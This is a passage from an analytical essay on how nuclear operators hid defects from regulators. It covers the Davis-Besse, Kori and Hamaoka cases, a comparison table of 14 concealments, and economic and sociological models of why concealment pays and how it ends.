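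A second jury convicted Siemaszko in August 2008. He argued that his drafts had been accurate and that others had introduced any errors in editing. The evidence supported him on one detail, since a compliance supervisor had deleted a note that four nozzles were hidden from view in 1996. But Siemaszko's own early drafts had overstated the 2000 inspection. A federal official testified that Siemaszko had admitted giving the NRC inaccurate or misleading information and had explained that the company regarded him as a hero and had paid him a $1,000 bonus. He received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine. He later accepted a ban from NRC-licensed work until April 2010, according to the NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case*.

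### Twelve minutes without power at Kori

Kori unit 1, near Busan, was South Korea's oldest power reactor. On the evening of 9 February 2012, while the reactor was shut down for refuelling, staff testing a relay that protects the main generator made a mistake that cut the unit off from the grid. One emergency diesel generator was out of service for maintenance, and another failed to start because of a fault in its compressed-air starting system, according to the official event report reproduced in Laka's *Loss of shutdown cooling due to station blackout during refueling outage*. For 12 minutes the plant had no power to cool the reactor core or the pool of used fuel. Staff could have started a third generator by hand, but they restored the grid connection first.

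The twelve-minute blackout at Kori was too short to damage the fuel. But a much longer loss of power had led to three meltdowns at Fukushima eleven months earlier, so Kori's managers knew how seriously others would take a blackout. The law required them to notify the regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC). The reactor's manager decided to conceal the blackout instead, according to World Nuclear News' *Power shortage prompts Kori 1 restart*. *Korean nuclear plant systematically covered up power glitch*, a news report, recounts that the NSSC said the plant chief, who was about to transfer to head office, gave the order.

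The decision closely resembles the one managers at Japan's Shika plant made in 1999, but at Kori the secrecy directly weakened the plant's defences. Prosecutors alleged that engineers left the failed generator broken until 13 February because repairing it would have revealed the blackout. Eco-Business' *IAEA to conduct inspection of Gori-1 blackout* reports that staff removed fuel from the reactor on 10 February, while the generator was still broken.

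The blackout stayed secret for about a month. Tradebomber's *South Korea* (2012) reports that a Busan city councillor overheard plant engineers talking about it in a restaurant, but this is a blog post and weak evidence for the details. The NSSC made the blackout public on 13 March. A week later its chairman, Kang Shang-Sun, said that a chief engineer and his colleagues had covered it up, according to AFP's *S. Koreans face punishment over nuclear plant power cut* (2012). A later report to the IAEA was milder, stating that the operator had not reported the event "in a timely manner", according to NucNet's *Human error blamed for loss of offsite power at Kori 1*.

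Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned operator, dismissed the manager. Its chief executive resigned in April (World Nuclear News, *Kim resigns over Kori*), and prosecutors charged five senior engineers with trying to cover up the blackout. The NSSC kept the reactor shut for safety inspections until it approved a restart in early July. Kim and Kang (2012), in *Kori 1 SBO and Maintenance Rule in Korea*, blamed the blackout partly on poor maintenance scheduling, which had left too few power sources available at once.

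### The forged certificates

Later in 2012 KHNP told the government that suppliers had deceived it. Eight companies had forged about 60 quality certificates covering 7,682 components delivered between 2003 and 2012, according to a World Nuclear Association account quoted by WISE International (2017), an anti-nuclear group. The parts were not considered critical to safety. Most were in units 5 and 6 of the Hanbit plant, and KHNP took both units offline while it replaced the parts.

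A more serious discovery followed in May 2013, when the NSSC found that four reactors had control cables with falsified test documents. Control cables carry signals to safety equipment and must keep working in the heat, steam and radiation of an accident. A cable can work for years in normal conditions and still fail in an accident, so only a proper test shows whether it is fit for use. The NSSC ordered two reactors to shut down and delayed the operation of two others, according to Bellona's *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down over forged reactor cabling* (2013). KHNP lost its second chief executive in little more than a year.

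On KHNP's account of the first batch, the company was a victim of concealment. It had accepted forged paperwork for nine years and could not have reported the forgeries before it discovered them. Checking certificates with the laboratories that supposedly issued them, or retesting a sample of parts, might have exposed the fraud sooner. Philip Andrews-Speed, a scholar of energy policy, found that South Korea had only partly resolved the problems behind its nuclear scandals (cited in WISE International, 2020).

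### What the regulators caught and missed

The NRC did better at Davis-Besse than its critics sometimes acknowledge. After the discovery at Oconee, it demanded a response from every similar plant, and it pressed Davis-Besse to shut down weeks earlier than the company wanted. That shutdown exposed the cavity, though partly by luck. The NRC's main failure was to accept a written account of the head's condition when better evidence was available.

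Investigators were much more effective afterwards. Unlike the Japanese officials who had asked TEPCO to check its own records, they collected the tapes, e-mails and drafts and questioned the staff. Prosecutors used this evidence to show how particular false sentences had reached the NRC. The NRC also ordered vulnerable plants to inspect their reactor heads directly. In 2010 these inspections revealed flaws in 24 nozzles of Davis-Besse's replacement head before any serious corrosion occurred.

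South Korea's regulator acted firmly once it knew about the blackout, but its inspections had not uncovered it. If the restaurant story is true, the secret came out because engineers talked in public. A more discreet staff might have kept the secret for years, as the staff at Shika did.

These cases show that concealment also happens in open states whose regulators are not captured. They are weaker evidence that strong oversight keeps it short. The misleading letters from Davis-Besse went undetected for a few months and the blackout at Kori for about a month, while TEPCO's staff hid some of their falsifications for decades. But FirstEnergy needed its account to be believed only until the spring, when it planned to inspect the reactor head anyway. The comparison also leaves out any undiscovered American or Korean concealments, and the longest-lasting ones are the most likely to be missing.

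## Hamaoka: earthquake data chosen to pass review, 2012–2026

Chubu Electric wanted to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant on Japan's Pacific coast and had to show that they could survive the worst earthquake expected at the site. Its staff selected earthquake calculations that suited the company, and for years they misled the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), the regulator that replaced NISA after Fukushima, about how they had selected them. Chubu had already admitted in 2002 that it had left cracks at Hamaoka out of its reports.

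Chubu appointed a committee of outside lawyers to investigate and published their report on 14 September 2026, according to CBC News (2026), a Nagoya broadcaster. The lawyers examined 225 earthquake calculations and found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). They could not judge the other 17 because too few records survived.

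### The figure that decides a restart

The design-basis ground motion is the strongest earthquake shaking that a nuclear plant must be able to withstand. The operator proposes it and the regulator reviews it. Engineers then use it in every later check of whether the buildings, pipes and equipment are strong enough. If the figure rises, the operator may have to strengthen parts of the plant that it thought were finished, and if it can't, the reactor stays shut.

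This mattered more at Hamaoka than almost anywhere else, because the plant lies where Japan expects a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough, a boundary between tectonic plates. After the Fukushima disaster, the government asked Chubu to shut down Hamaoka, its only nuclear plant. The company built a 22-metre sea wall and applied to restart unit 4 in February 2014 and unit 3 in June 2015, according to a Chubu briefing of February 2026. In September 2023 the NRA broadly accepted the company's design-basis ground motion, which had a peak acceleration of 1,200 gal, or about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity.

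Engineers commonly calculate such a figure in one of two ways, which the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center explains in its Japanese newsletter. They can put the earthquake's size and distance into a formula fitted to past records, or model the fault as a surface and simulate how it breaks. The fraud at Hamaoka concerned the second method.

Chubu's simulations built up a large earthquake from many small ones, using random numbers for details that nobody can know in advance, such as the exact points on the fault where the shaking starts. Each run therefore produced a different wave, a record of how the ground would move over time. Chubu told the NRA that it produced 20 waves with different random numbers and used the one closest to their average as the "representative wave". It measured closeness by comparing response spectra, curves that show how strongly a wave would shake structures with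 different natural frequencies.

### How staff chose the waves

Staff actually used two other methods, which Chubu described in its interim report of 31 March 2026 to the authorities. In the first, which was in use by about 2012, staff produced many sets of 20 waves, for example 100 sets, and correctly found the representative wave of each. They then submitted the set they preferred and did not mention the others.

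In 2018, staff began using a second method. They pooled all the waves (for example, 2,000) in a spreadsheet and picked out those that fitted under a design curve the company had already drawn. They chose one of these as the representative wave, then searched the pool for 19 others that would make it the closest of the 20 to their average.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. It uses sets of five waves instead of 20 and compares only their peak accelerations. Suppose a computer produces three sets, with these peaks in gal:

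- Set A: 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,250 and 1,350
- Set B: 850, 950, 1,010, 1,120 and 1,170
- Set C: 980, 1,080, 1,190, 1,260 and 1,390

The 15 waves average 1,107 gal. An honest operator that had decided in advance to run only set A would report 1,100.

| Method | Peaks shown to the regulator (gal) | Average | Representative wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set, as Chubu described it | 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,250, 1,350 | 1,120 | 1,100 |
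| Lowest of three sets | 850, 950, 1,010, 1,120, 1,170 | 1,020 | 1,010 |
| Wave first, companions afterwards | 850, 900, 950, 980, 1,080 | 952 | 950 |

A reviewer who checked the arithmetic would find no mistake, because the computer calculated each peak correctly and the representative wave in each row is the closest to the average of the five. But the last figure is 14 percent below the average of all 15 waves, and the reviewer sees only five of them.

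The second method can also lower the result much further than the first. If the peaks follow a bell curve, the lowest average among 100 sets of 20 waves will be only about half a standard deviation below the true average, because an average of 20 waves varies far less than a single wave. Putting the 20 lowest of 2,000 waves into one set can bring the average more than two and a half standard deviations below the true one. Chubu's actual reduction was probably smaller, since its staff had to fit whole spectra in three directions, not just one peak.

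The first method was selective reporting, because Chubu submitted a genuine set but chose it in a misleading way. The second came closer to falsification, because staff put together a set that no single run had produced. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Koshun Yamaoka, the NRA commissioner in charge of reviewing earthquake data, compared it to fabrication or falsification in scientific research. Chubu also gave the NRA a false description of both methods.

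Nobody has published an estimate of how much stronger the design-basis motion should have been. Chubu wrote in March that it had not established what a proper selection of data would have produced. Tetsuya Toyoda, the head of its nuclear department, thought staff had probably intended to make the shaking look smaller.

### Why they did it

Chubu began using the second method after the NRA made the review harder. In May 2018 the NRA told Chubu to include an earthquake on the A-17 fault, which lies close to the plant and would rupture towards it. It also told Chubu to assume that earthquakes near the site could begin at a shallower depth, and Chubu changed its figure from 8 km to 5 km. Staff had to recalculate, and the first method no longer gave them a wave they considered suitable.

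They later used the second method for earthquakes in which the plate boundary and a nearby fault break together. They expected these earthquakes to be so strong that they did not try the first method. Before settling on a wave, they checked it with the colleagues who designed the plant's equipment and buildings. They therefore seem to have chosen the earthquake to suit the plant, although the review was supposed to establish whether the plant could withstand the earthquake.

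The committee put much of the blame on pressure from senior managers, who had made an early restart a main business target and harshly reprimanded the permit team for delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). That pressure explains the second method better than the first, because staff were already choosing among sets by 2012, at least a year before the new safety standards came into force and two years before Chubu applied for a restart. Frustration with a slow review can't have started the practice, though it may have made it worse.

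The committee also wrote that staff had a "unique theory of justification" and a peculiar sense of what was right, as quoted in a blog post on the report by the software engineer Takashi Wakasugi (2026). Wakasugi concluded from the report that staff kept deceiving the NRA partly to cover up earlier false statements, much as TEPCO's engineers had done. Hiroyuki Okada (2026), in the business magazine *Toyo Keizai*, stressed the company's fixation on the restart and its intolerance of dissent.

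Choosing among simulated waves can be defensible. The random numbers used to generate them do not describe anything real, so no run is more correct than another, and an engineer may have good reasons for preferring one. In 31 of the 225 cases, Chubu's staff reused the random numbers from a related calculation so that any difference between the two results would reflect the earthquake and not chance. That is sensible, although any bias in the first choice carries over to the second. The committee's total of 208 must include some of these cases, because there are only 194 others. Staff who believed their choices were sound could have explained them to the NRA and let it decide.

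### The warnings inside Chubu

Some employees wanted Chubu to do that. In August 2018, someone in the department responsible for the earthquake work pointed out that the review documents did not explain how staff chose the representative waves, but the company did not change them. At a review meeting in January 2019, it told the NRA that it took the wave closest to the average of 20. The company had mostly been silent about its method before then, according to its own chronology, but from then on it gave a false account. Employees kept objecting and asked that the documents describe what staff really did.

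World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports the committee's finding that whistleblowers raised concerns in 2019 and 2021 and that senior managers dismissed them. These dates do not necessarily conflict with Chubu's, because the company was describing objections within one department, while the committee was describing complaints that reached senior management.

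Chubu also had formal checks, but they failed. In June 2018 it appointed experienced specialists from outside the earthquake team to examine the review documents, because the NRA had complained that supporting evidence was repeatedly missing. But the person who approved a document did not have to check that anyone had acted on the specialists' comments. Only a few people reviewed the choice of waves, and they did not write down their reasons. The department had no proper plan for the work, and its quality assurance staff did not object to this. Wakasugi notes that the company's whistleblower helpline also failed.

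### How the fraud came out

In February 2025 the NRA received a tip from outside the company. On 15 May the NRA asked Chubu to explain how it had set the design-basis ground motion. Chubu staff met NRA officials six days later. Chubu's president was then told that staff could answer the technical questions, but he was not told of any suspected misconduct.

On 30 October the NRA asked for Chubu's contracts and the simulation contractors' reports, and insisted on originals. Some of these reports recorded that waves in a set had been swapped for others. In late November the earthquake department admitted to Chubu's compliance office that it had no reasonable explanation. The president learned of the problem on 2 December, the company told the NRA on 18 December, and the public found out on 5 January 2026. As with GE's copies of TEPCO's inspection reports, a contractor's records exposed what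 the operator had concealed.

The NRA suspended its review two days after the announcement. On 14 January it ordered Chubu to report the facts by the end of March, and on 26 January it began an inspection. In July its officials announced that the deception had continued during their inquiry. After their questioning began in May 2025, Chubu had collected data on the selected waves and rewritten them, which affected 69 of the 225 cases. The officials also found that Chubu had asked a contractor to choose favourable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. "We suspect there was a cover-up," NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka told reporters, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

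The NRA handled its tip better than MITI had handled Kei Sugaoka's letter about TEPCO in 2000, because it asked for documents written by others instead of accepting the company's word. But eleven months passed between the tip and the inspection, and for eight of them Chubu's staff knew what the NRA was asking about. An unannounced inspection in the spring of 2025 might have secured the data before anyone rewrote them. According to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026), Chubu had also kept almost no records of how it set the design-basis motion, which made the contractors' reports even more important.

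### What it cost

Hamaoka had been shut since 2011, so no reactor ran on the basis of the false data and the fraud exposed nobody to a nuclear accident. The fraud was meant to secure a restart, but it led Chubu to withdraw both applications. The company decided to do so on 14 September 2026, before the NRA had decided whether to reject them, and filed the withdrawal documents later that month. Chubu says it intends to reapply, but it would have to start again after more than twelve years of review.

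President Kingo Hayashi and chairman Satoru Katsuno resigned at the end of September, although the committee had not linked either directly to the manipulation. In October Chubu announced a special loss of about 380 billion yen, mostly because its nuclear assets had lost value. It expected a record net loss of 21.5 billion yen for the year instead of a profit of 160 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026). The new president, Minoru Yasui, said the losses did not mean the plant would close for good.

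The penalties for individuals have been much smaller. In November Chubu disciplined seven former executives. It sought the return of half of six months' pay from Katsuno, who was president during part of the misconduct, and half of two years' salary from a former head of the earthquake department, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). Hayashi received no penalty.

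The industry ministry concluded on 30 October that it needed to order Chubu to improve its management, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site. Chubu responded on 26 November with a plan of 36 measures, which an outside committee will monitor. On 1 December Xinhua, citing Japanese media and their unnamed sources, reported that NRA officials had rated the breach at the most serious of four levels. The NRA was expected to penalise Chubu before the end of the year.

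Chubu's conduct may also harm other operators. Two Hamaoka reactors were among 17 at various stages of the restart review, and Japanese media expected the scandal to revive public doubts about nuclear power in general.

### Why the NRA missed it

Unlike NISA, the NRA was not a captured regulator. It had made Chubu treat A-17 as an active fault, assume shallower earthquakes and consider several faults breaking together, all against the company's interests. Chubu had to state these assumptions openly, but the documents did not show its choice of random numbers, and the 20 curves that the NRA saw met the rule that Chubu had described.

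The NRA also had about 44,000 pages of Chubu's review documents to read for unit 4 alone, and the technical reports behind them came to about 78,000 pages. Officials who trusted the short description of the method had little reason to open a contractor's report. According to Wakasugi, the causes that the committee identified included features of the system that made misconduct unlikely to come to light.

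The NRA never ran the earthquake calculations itself during the review. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, raised this on 24 November. He cited the committee's report as evidence that Chubu's staff had most feared an independent calculation by the NRA, and that such checks would have prevented some of the misconduct. Yamanaka replied that the NRA would not run its own calculations, but was considering whether to require operators to keep important data traceable. *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, reports the exchange and supports Tatsumi's side.

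Traceable data would have helped, since the contractors' reports exposed the fraud once the NRA asked for them. But the operator would still hold the records, and Chubu rewrote some of its data while under investigation. Independent calculations would be harder to defeat, though they would not give a clear answer in every case. The NRA would use different random numbers from the operator's and so get different waves, which means a single discrepancy would prove little. A pattern would be much better evidence, because an honest operator's waves should be stronger than the NRA's about as often as they are weaker. The chance of an honest operator's waves being weaker in all of 20 independent cases is about one in a million. The NRA could therefore check a sample instead of repeating all 225 calculations.

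It could also choose the random numbers itself and give them to the operator before the simulations begin. The operator would then have only one set of waves to submit, and anyone with the same software could reproduce it.

### The search for similar cases

Chubu has looked for similar misconduct in the rest of its restart application. By March 2026, it had compared the review documents for unit 4 with the technical reports behind them and found no other case where staff had described one method and used another. But the groups that wrote the documents did most of this checking, and they had not finished checking the earthquake calculations. Like TEPCO's search in 2002, Chubu's can't detect misconduct that left no trace in the technical reports, which the company acknowledged.

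There is even less evidence about other operators. In January the NRA planned to urge them to prepare proper documents for their own reviews, which may improve future applications but does not check past ones. Reporting on the Hamaoka affair has not revealed similar manipulation elsewhere, but this is only mildly reassuring, because Chubu's documents had also looked sound until an outside tip led the NRA to question them.

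## Why hiding a defect can pay, and how concealment ends

Chubu's false account of its earthquake data lasted until someone outside the company tipped off the regulator. The table compares it with 13 other concealments. The time hidden ends when the people from whom the operator or government hid the fact first learned it.

| Case | Hidden fact | Who knew | Main motive | Time hidden | What exposed it |
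|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak, 1957 | Explosion of a waste tank | Soviet officials and, from 1959, the CIA | Political | 19 years | Article by an exiled Soviet scientist |
| Windscale, 1957 | Full findings on the fire's causes | Macmillan, senior officials and the inquiry | Political | 30 years | Scheduled opening of government papers |
| Leningrad, 1975 | Accident that damaged the core | The ministry that ran the plant, and its staff | Political | More than 10 years | Inquiries after Chernobyl |
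| Chernobyl, April 1986 | The explosion | Plant managers and Soviet leaders | Political | Less than 3 days | Radiation alarm in Sweden |
| Chernobyl, August 1986 | A scram could raise the power | Soviet leaders and the designers | Political and commercial | About a year | Foreign analysis of Soviet data |
| TEPCO, 1986–2002 | Cracks in reactors | Maintenance staff, managers and contractors | Commercial | Up to 16 years | Letter from a contractor's former inspector |
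| Other Japanese utilities, to 2002 | Cracks in reactors | Company staff | Reputational | Up to 14 years | Record search ordered by NISA |
| Fukushima Daiichi 3, 1978 | Accidental chain reaction | Shift staff and a Toshiba engineer | Unknown | 28 years | Record search ordered by NISA |
| Shika, 1999 | Accidental chain reaction | Plant managers and staff | Commercial | Almost 8 years | Record search ordered by NISA |
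| TEPCO, 2008 | Estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami | Engineers and managers in the nuclear division | Commercial and reputational | Almost 3 years | TEPCO's own report to NISA |
| TEPCO, 2011 | Instruction to avoid the word "meltdown" | The president and press staff | Reputational | 5 years | Questions from Niigata prefecture |
| Davis-Besse, 2001 | How little of the reactor head staff had seen | Engineers and managers | Commercial | 6 months | Special inspection that the NRC had pressed for |
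| Kori, 2012 | Twelve minutes without power | Plant managers and staff | Reputational | 1 month | Reportedly, engineers' talk in a restaurant |
| Hamaoka, 2012–2025 | How staff chose earthquake data | Earthquake staff and some senior managers | Commercial | About 13 years | Tip from outside the company |

Informants or loose talk exposed four of the 14 cases (Mayak, TEPCO's cracks, Kori and Hamaoka). Record searches ordered by the regulator exposed three, and outside measurement or calculation exposed two. The other five came out in five different ways, none of them routine inspection.

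Four is a generous count of the cases that insiders exposed. Zhores Medvedev never worked at Mayak, the engineers at Kori did not mean to tell anyone, and nobody has said publicly who sent the tip about Hamaoka. Only Kei Sugaoka, who wrote to the Japanese ministry about TEPCO, was clearly a whistleblower. However, the count leaves out Shika, which was exposed by a search that succeeded because an employee answered a questionnaire honestly.

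Routine inspections find ordinary faults. NRC inspectors found 12,170 safety violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, according to GAO. Inspectors are much less likely to find something that staff have worked to hide. In several cases the decisive evidence was a copy the concealers did not control, such as GE's inspection documents, the Toshiba engineer's memo or the reports of Chubu's simulation contractors.

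### The arithmetic of hiding a defect

Suppose an operator finds a defect that nobody else knows about. Disclosing it will cost an amount D, mainly for repairs and lost output. If the operator hides it, there is a probability p that somebody will expose the concealment, which brings a penalty F. There is also an extra probability q of an accident, in which the operator itself would lose L. An operator that cares only about its own money will hide the defect when

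D > pF + qL

In an invented example, disclosing a defect leads to a $60 million outage. Hiding it carries a 10 percent chance of a $300 million penalty and a 0.1 percent chance of an accident that costs the operator $5 billion. The expected penalty is $30 million and the expected accident loss is $5 million, so hiding the defect costs $35 million on average, $25 million less than disclosing it.

| Situation | Cost of disclosing ($ million) | Expected cost of hiding ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
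|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 60 | 35 | Hide |
| Chance of exposure rises to 20 percent | 60 | 65 | Disclose |
| A new rule lets the reactor run with minor flaws, so disclosure costs only an assessment | 10 | At most 35 | Disclose |
| The operator hid the defect last year and would pay the full penalty if it confessed | 360 | 35 | Hide |

Disclosure becomes cheaper than concealment when the chance of exposure passes about 18 percent. Japan's 2003 rule on assessed cracks instead lowered the cost of disclosure. The last row helps to explain why concealment lasts so long. Once an operator has lied, confessing brings the costs of both the outage and the lie, and in this example confessing now would cost more than even certain exposure later. TEPCO's staff were in this position by 1998. A regulator can change the choice by penalizing a confession much less than a concealment it discovers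 itself.

The inequality leaves out losses to other people. If the same accident would also cost the public $100 billion, the defect imposes an expected loss of $100 million on the public, which is more than the outage would cost. The calculation also leaves out other operators' losses, unless they can reward or punish the operator with the defect.

Even the operator's own loss from an accident is limited. *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft study for the NRC (Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, 1992), pointed out that shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth, while a serious accident could cost far more. Insurance covers part of the rest, and the Price-Anderson Act, an American law, caps what utilities must pay. When Dubin and Rothwell wrote *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987), the act required plants to maintain about $660 million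 of liability cover. Most customers could not punish an unsafe utility either, because they had no other supplier.

Fines have often been too small to deter concealment. The Los Angeles Times' *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (1991) reported fines of $2,500 to $1.25 million for a single offence. An operator that hid a defect to avoid a $60 million outage would save money even if it were fined every time. Operators have much more to fear from a long shutdown, like the one that idled all 17 of TEPCO's reactors, or from losing a restart, as Chubu did.

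The penalty also has to account for cases that nobody discovers. Davis-Besse's owner paid a penalty that reflected the revenue it had gained from delay. A penalty equal to the gain removes the profit from concealment only if exposure is certain. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the penalty must be ten times the gain, or $550 million in the example.

The person who decides whether to report an event may have quite different incentives from the company. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, modelled the choice of a French plant manager, who might have to make expensive changes after reporting an event, or lose pay if a bonus depends on the number of events. In the model, a manager reports nothing if the sanction for reporting an event is greater than the expected penalty for hiding it. This fits cases like Kori, where KHNP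 as a whole had little to gain and much to lose from hiding so short a blackout, but a plant chief about to move to head office reportedly ordered the cover-up.

### Why silence does not give operators away

Economists have a good argument that concealment by silence should fail. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) described a "persuasion game" in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a buyer or regulator. It may withhold facts but cannot misstate them. If disclosure costs nothing and the regulator can tell when the firm is withholding something, the regulator should assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the firm does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

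In an invented example, ten plants have each measured one crack, with depths of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 millimetres. The regulator knows that every plant has measured. If all ten stay silent, it assumes that each crack has the average depth, 5.5 millimetres. The plants with cracks of 5 millimetres or less look better if they disclose, so they do. The average among the silent plants is now 8 millimetres, so the plants with cracks of 6 and 7 millimetres also disclose. This continues until only the plant with the 10-millimetre crack is silent, and the regulator can infer its depth.

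Ronald Dye explained in 1985 why this can break down. The regulator may not know whether a silent plant has any information. If we add ten plants that have the same mix of crack depths but have never measured them, the plants that know their cracks are 7 to 10 millimetres deep can stay silent among them. The average crack in the silent group is about 6.4 millimetres deep, so a plant with a 7-millimetre crack looks better if it says nothing. Even a perfectly rational regulator cannot tell which silent plants are hiding something.

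Hamaoka fits Dye's account closely. The regulator did not know that Chubu had produced thousands of other waves, so it could infer nothing from their absence. NISA was in the same position over TEPCO's 15.7-metre tsunami estimate. In other cases, such as TEPCO's cracks and Davis-Besse's letters, the operators made false statements, which violates Milgrom's separate assumption that firms cannot do so. Even a sceptical regulator that interprets silence correctly gains little if it cannot check what the operator writes.

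Compulsory disclosure can discourage firms from looking for defects. In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1984, revised 1985) analysed a seller who can choose whether to test a product. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller tested and disliked the result, so the seller has to test to reassure them. When the law requires sellers to disclose every result, buyers can take silence as evidence that the seller never tested, which makes it safer for the seller not to test.

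Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, found a similar trade-off in a model where the firm can break the rule. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes the firm search less for information, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting. Firms can also choose uninformative tests. According to DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers decide what to measure.

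The nuclear record hints that operators may avoid looking for defects they would have to report. Davis-Besse never fitted the doors that would have let staff see the whole reactor head, and TEPCO never examined in detail the cracks in four shrouds it had replaced. But nobody has shown that either company avoided looking for that reason, and cost and overconfidence explain both cases well enough. Nuclear regulators usually respond to this problem by requiring the test as well as the report, as Japan did for cracks in 2003. That works only for known kinds of defect, because no rule can require a test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

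### When a defect stops looking like one

In all these models, the people involved know they are hiding something. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan came to doubt this assumption while studying the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. Engineers had been finding damaged rings since 1981.

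In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed safety rules, although she had begun with the common view that they knowingly broke them to keep to the launch schedule. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. When some appeared, engineers analysed it, decided that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Similar damage on the next flight then looked normal, and engineers could accept slightly worse damage by slightly widening their definition of normal. No single decision looked reckless to the people making it. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

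Staff at Davis-Besse came to see boric acid on the reactor head as normal in much the same way, and Yuri Cherkashov's 1984 letter about the RBMK's control rods suggests a similar attitude. Their estimate of q had fallen almost to zero. They did not expect an accident, so they were not weighing one against an outage.

Vaughan's account works less well for deliberate deception. TEPCO's staff at Fukushima Daiichi painted repair clamps black, which they would not have done if they had seen nothing wrong with the repair. The two explanations can still apply to the same people at different times. TEPCO's engineers seem to have begun by treating small cracks as normal and ended by lying to hide their omissions. Heavier penalties might deter the lying but would do little about the earlier acceptance of cracks, since people do not expect punishment for something they consider normal. An outsider who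 has not watched the deviation grow is more likely to question it.

### What inspection data can reveal

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than a thousand NRC inspections to try to measure how operators in general respond to incentives, which case histories cannot do. Inspectors' findings reflect both how often operators broke the rules and how much the inspectors noticed. He therefore estimated the two together, allowing for violations that inspectors missed and for those that persisted from one inspection to the next.

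If one inspector finds eight violations on average and another finds four at similar plants, the second is probably missing at least half. The comparison cannot reveal violations that both inspectors miss, so the model has to make assumptions about them. Bizet and colleagues criticised Feinstein's assumptions as strong and rather arbitrary.

Nichols and colleagues report that Feinstein studied 17 plants and found that neither an owner's financial distress nor past NRC sanctions predicted violations, though the type of reactor did. This gives some reason to doubt that fines change behaviour, but the sample was small. Some undetected violations are honest oversights, so Feinstein's method measures more than concealment.

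The chance of detection also seems to depend on who inspects the plant. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (*Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, 2024) studied all American nuclear plants and found more safety incidents at those farther from the NRC's regional offices, even though every plant has resident inspectors. The NRC assigned less experienced inspectors to the more distant plants, and staff at those plants were less well trained for emergencies.

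### Does commercial pressure make plants less safe?

The inequality might suggest that operators under more commercial pressure will run more dangerous plants. Hausman (2014) tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*. Around 2001, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies that had to compete in electricity markets. She compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at those the utilities kept, which removes trends common to both groups.

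The sold reactors were, if anything, safer afterwards. Hausman looked at fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and unplanned power changes that signalled a malfunction. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but their direction is the same under several methods. Other researchers found that output at the sold plants rose by about 10 percentage points, so any improvement in safety does not seem to have come from running the reactors less.

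She argued that this is because a competitive company loses profits during an outage, whereas regulated utilities could largely pass costs on to customers, so companies that lose more from breakdowns maintain their plants better. She added that this depends on a strong regulator able to close unsafe plants, and that it might not hold at a plant near the end of its life, where the owner has few future profits to protect.

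Hausman's result is about how carefully owners ran their plants, which is separate from how candid they were about defects. When outages become more expensive, owners work harder to prevent defects, but D, the cost of admitting to one, also rises. Two of her measures, fires and unplanned power changes, are fairly hard to hide, so they are good evidence that the plants were safer but poor evidence of whether owners reported hidden cracks. TEPCO's engineers had an interest in running plants reliably, yet they habitually falsified records.

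### Getting people to report

Bizet and colleagues came closer to measuring candour. Since 2006, each French district (*département*) with a nuclear plant has had to fund a local commission of politicians, environmentalists, trade unionists and experts. The commission meets the plant's managers and informs residents, but it cannot punish anyone. Budgets ranged from €4,000 to €198,000 a year, and the better-funded commissions could hire independent experts.

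A district might spend more on watching a plant it already distrusted, so directly comparing budgets with reports would mislead. The researchers therefore used budget changes that followed errors in the districts' forecasts of their own revenue, errors that should be unrelated to the plant. Their data covered 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015, or 234 reactor-years. An extra €2,000 for a commission raised compliance with reporting rules by about 1 percent.

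More reports could have meant more faults, so the researchers also looked at automatic shutdowns, which managers cannot hide. Neither the shutdowns nor the reactors' reliability changed significantly, so managers were most likely reporting more of what was already happening. *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, a later version with records going back to 1978, again found more compliance and little or no direct effect on safety. The result depends heavily on the forecasting errors being a fair natural experiment, since an ordinary regression found no significant effect of budgets. Still, it is some of the best evidence that modest outside scrutiny can make nuclear managers more honest.

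Another approach is to reduce the punishment for reporting. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes in confidence without being punished, except for gross negligence and similar offences. The Danish air traffic service says it received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Almost all of the increase must have come from greater willingness to report, since mistakes could not have become 65 times as common in a year.

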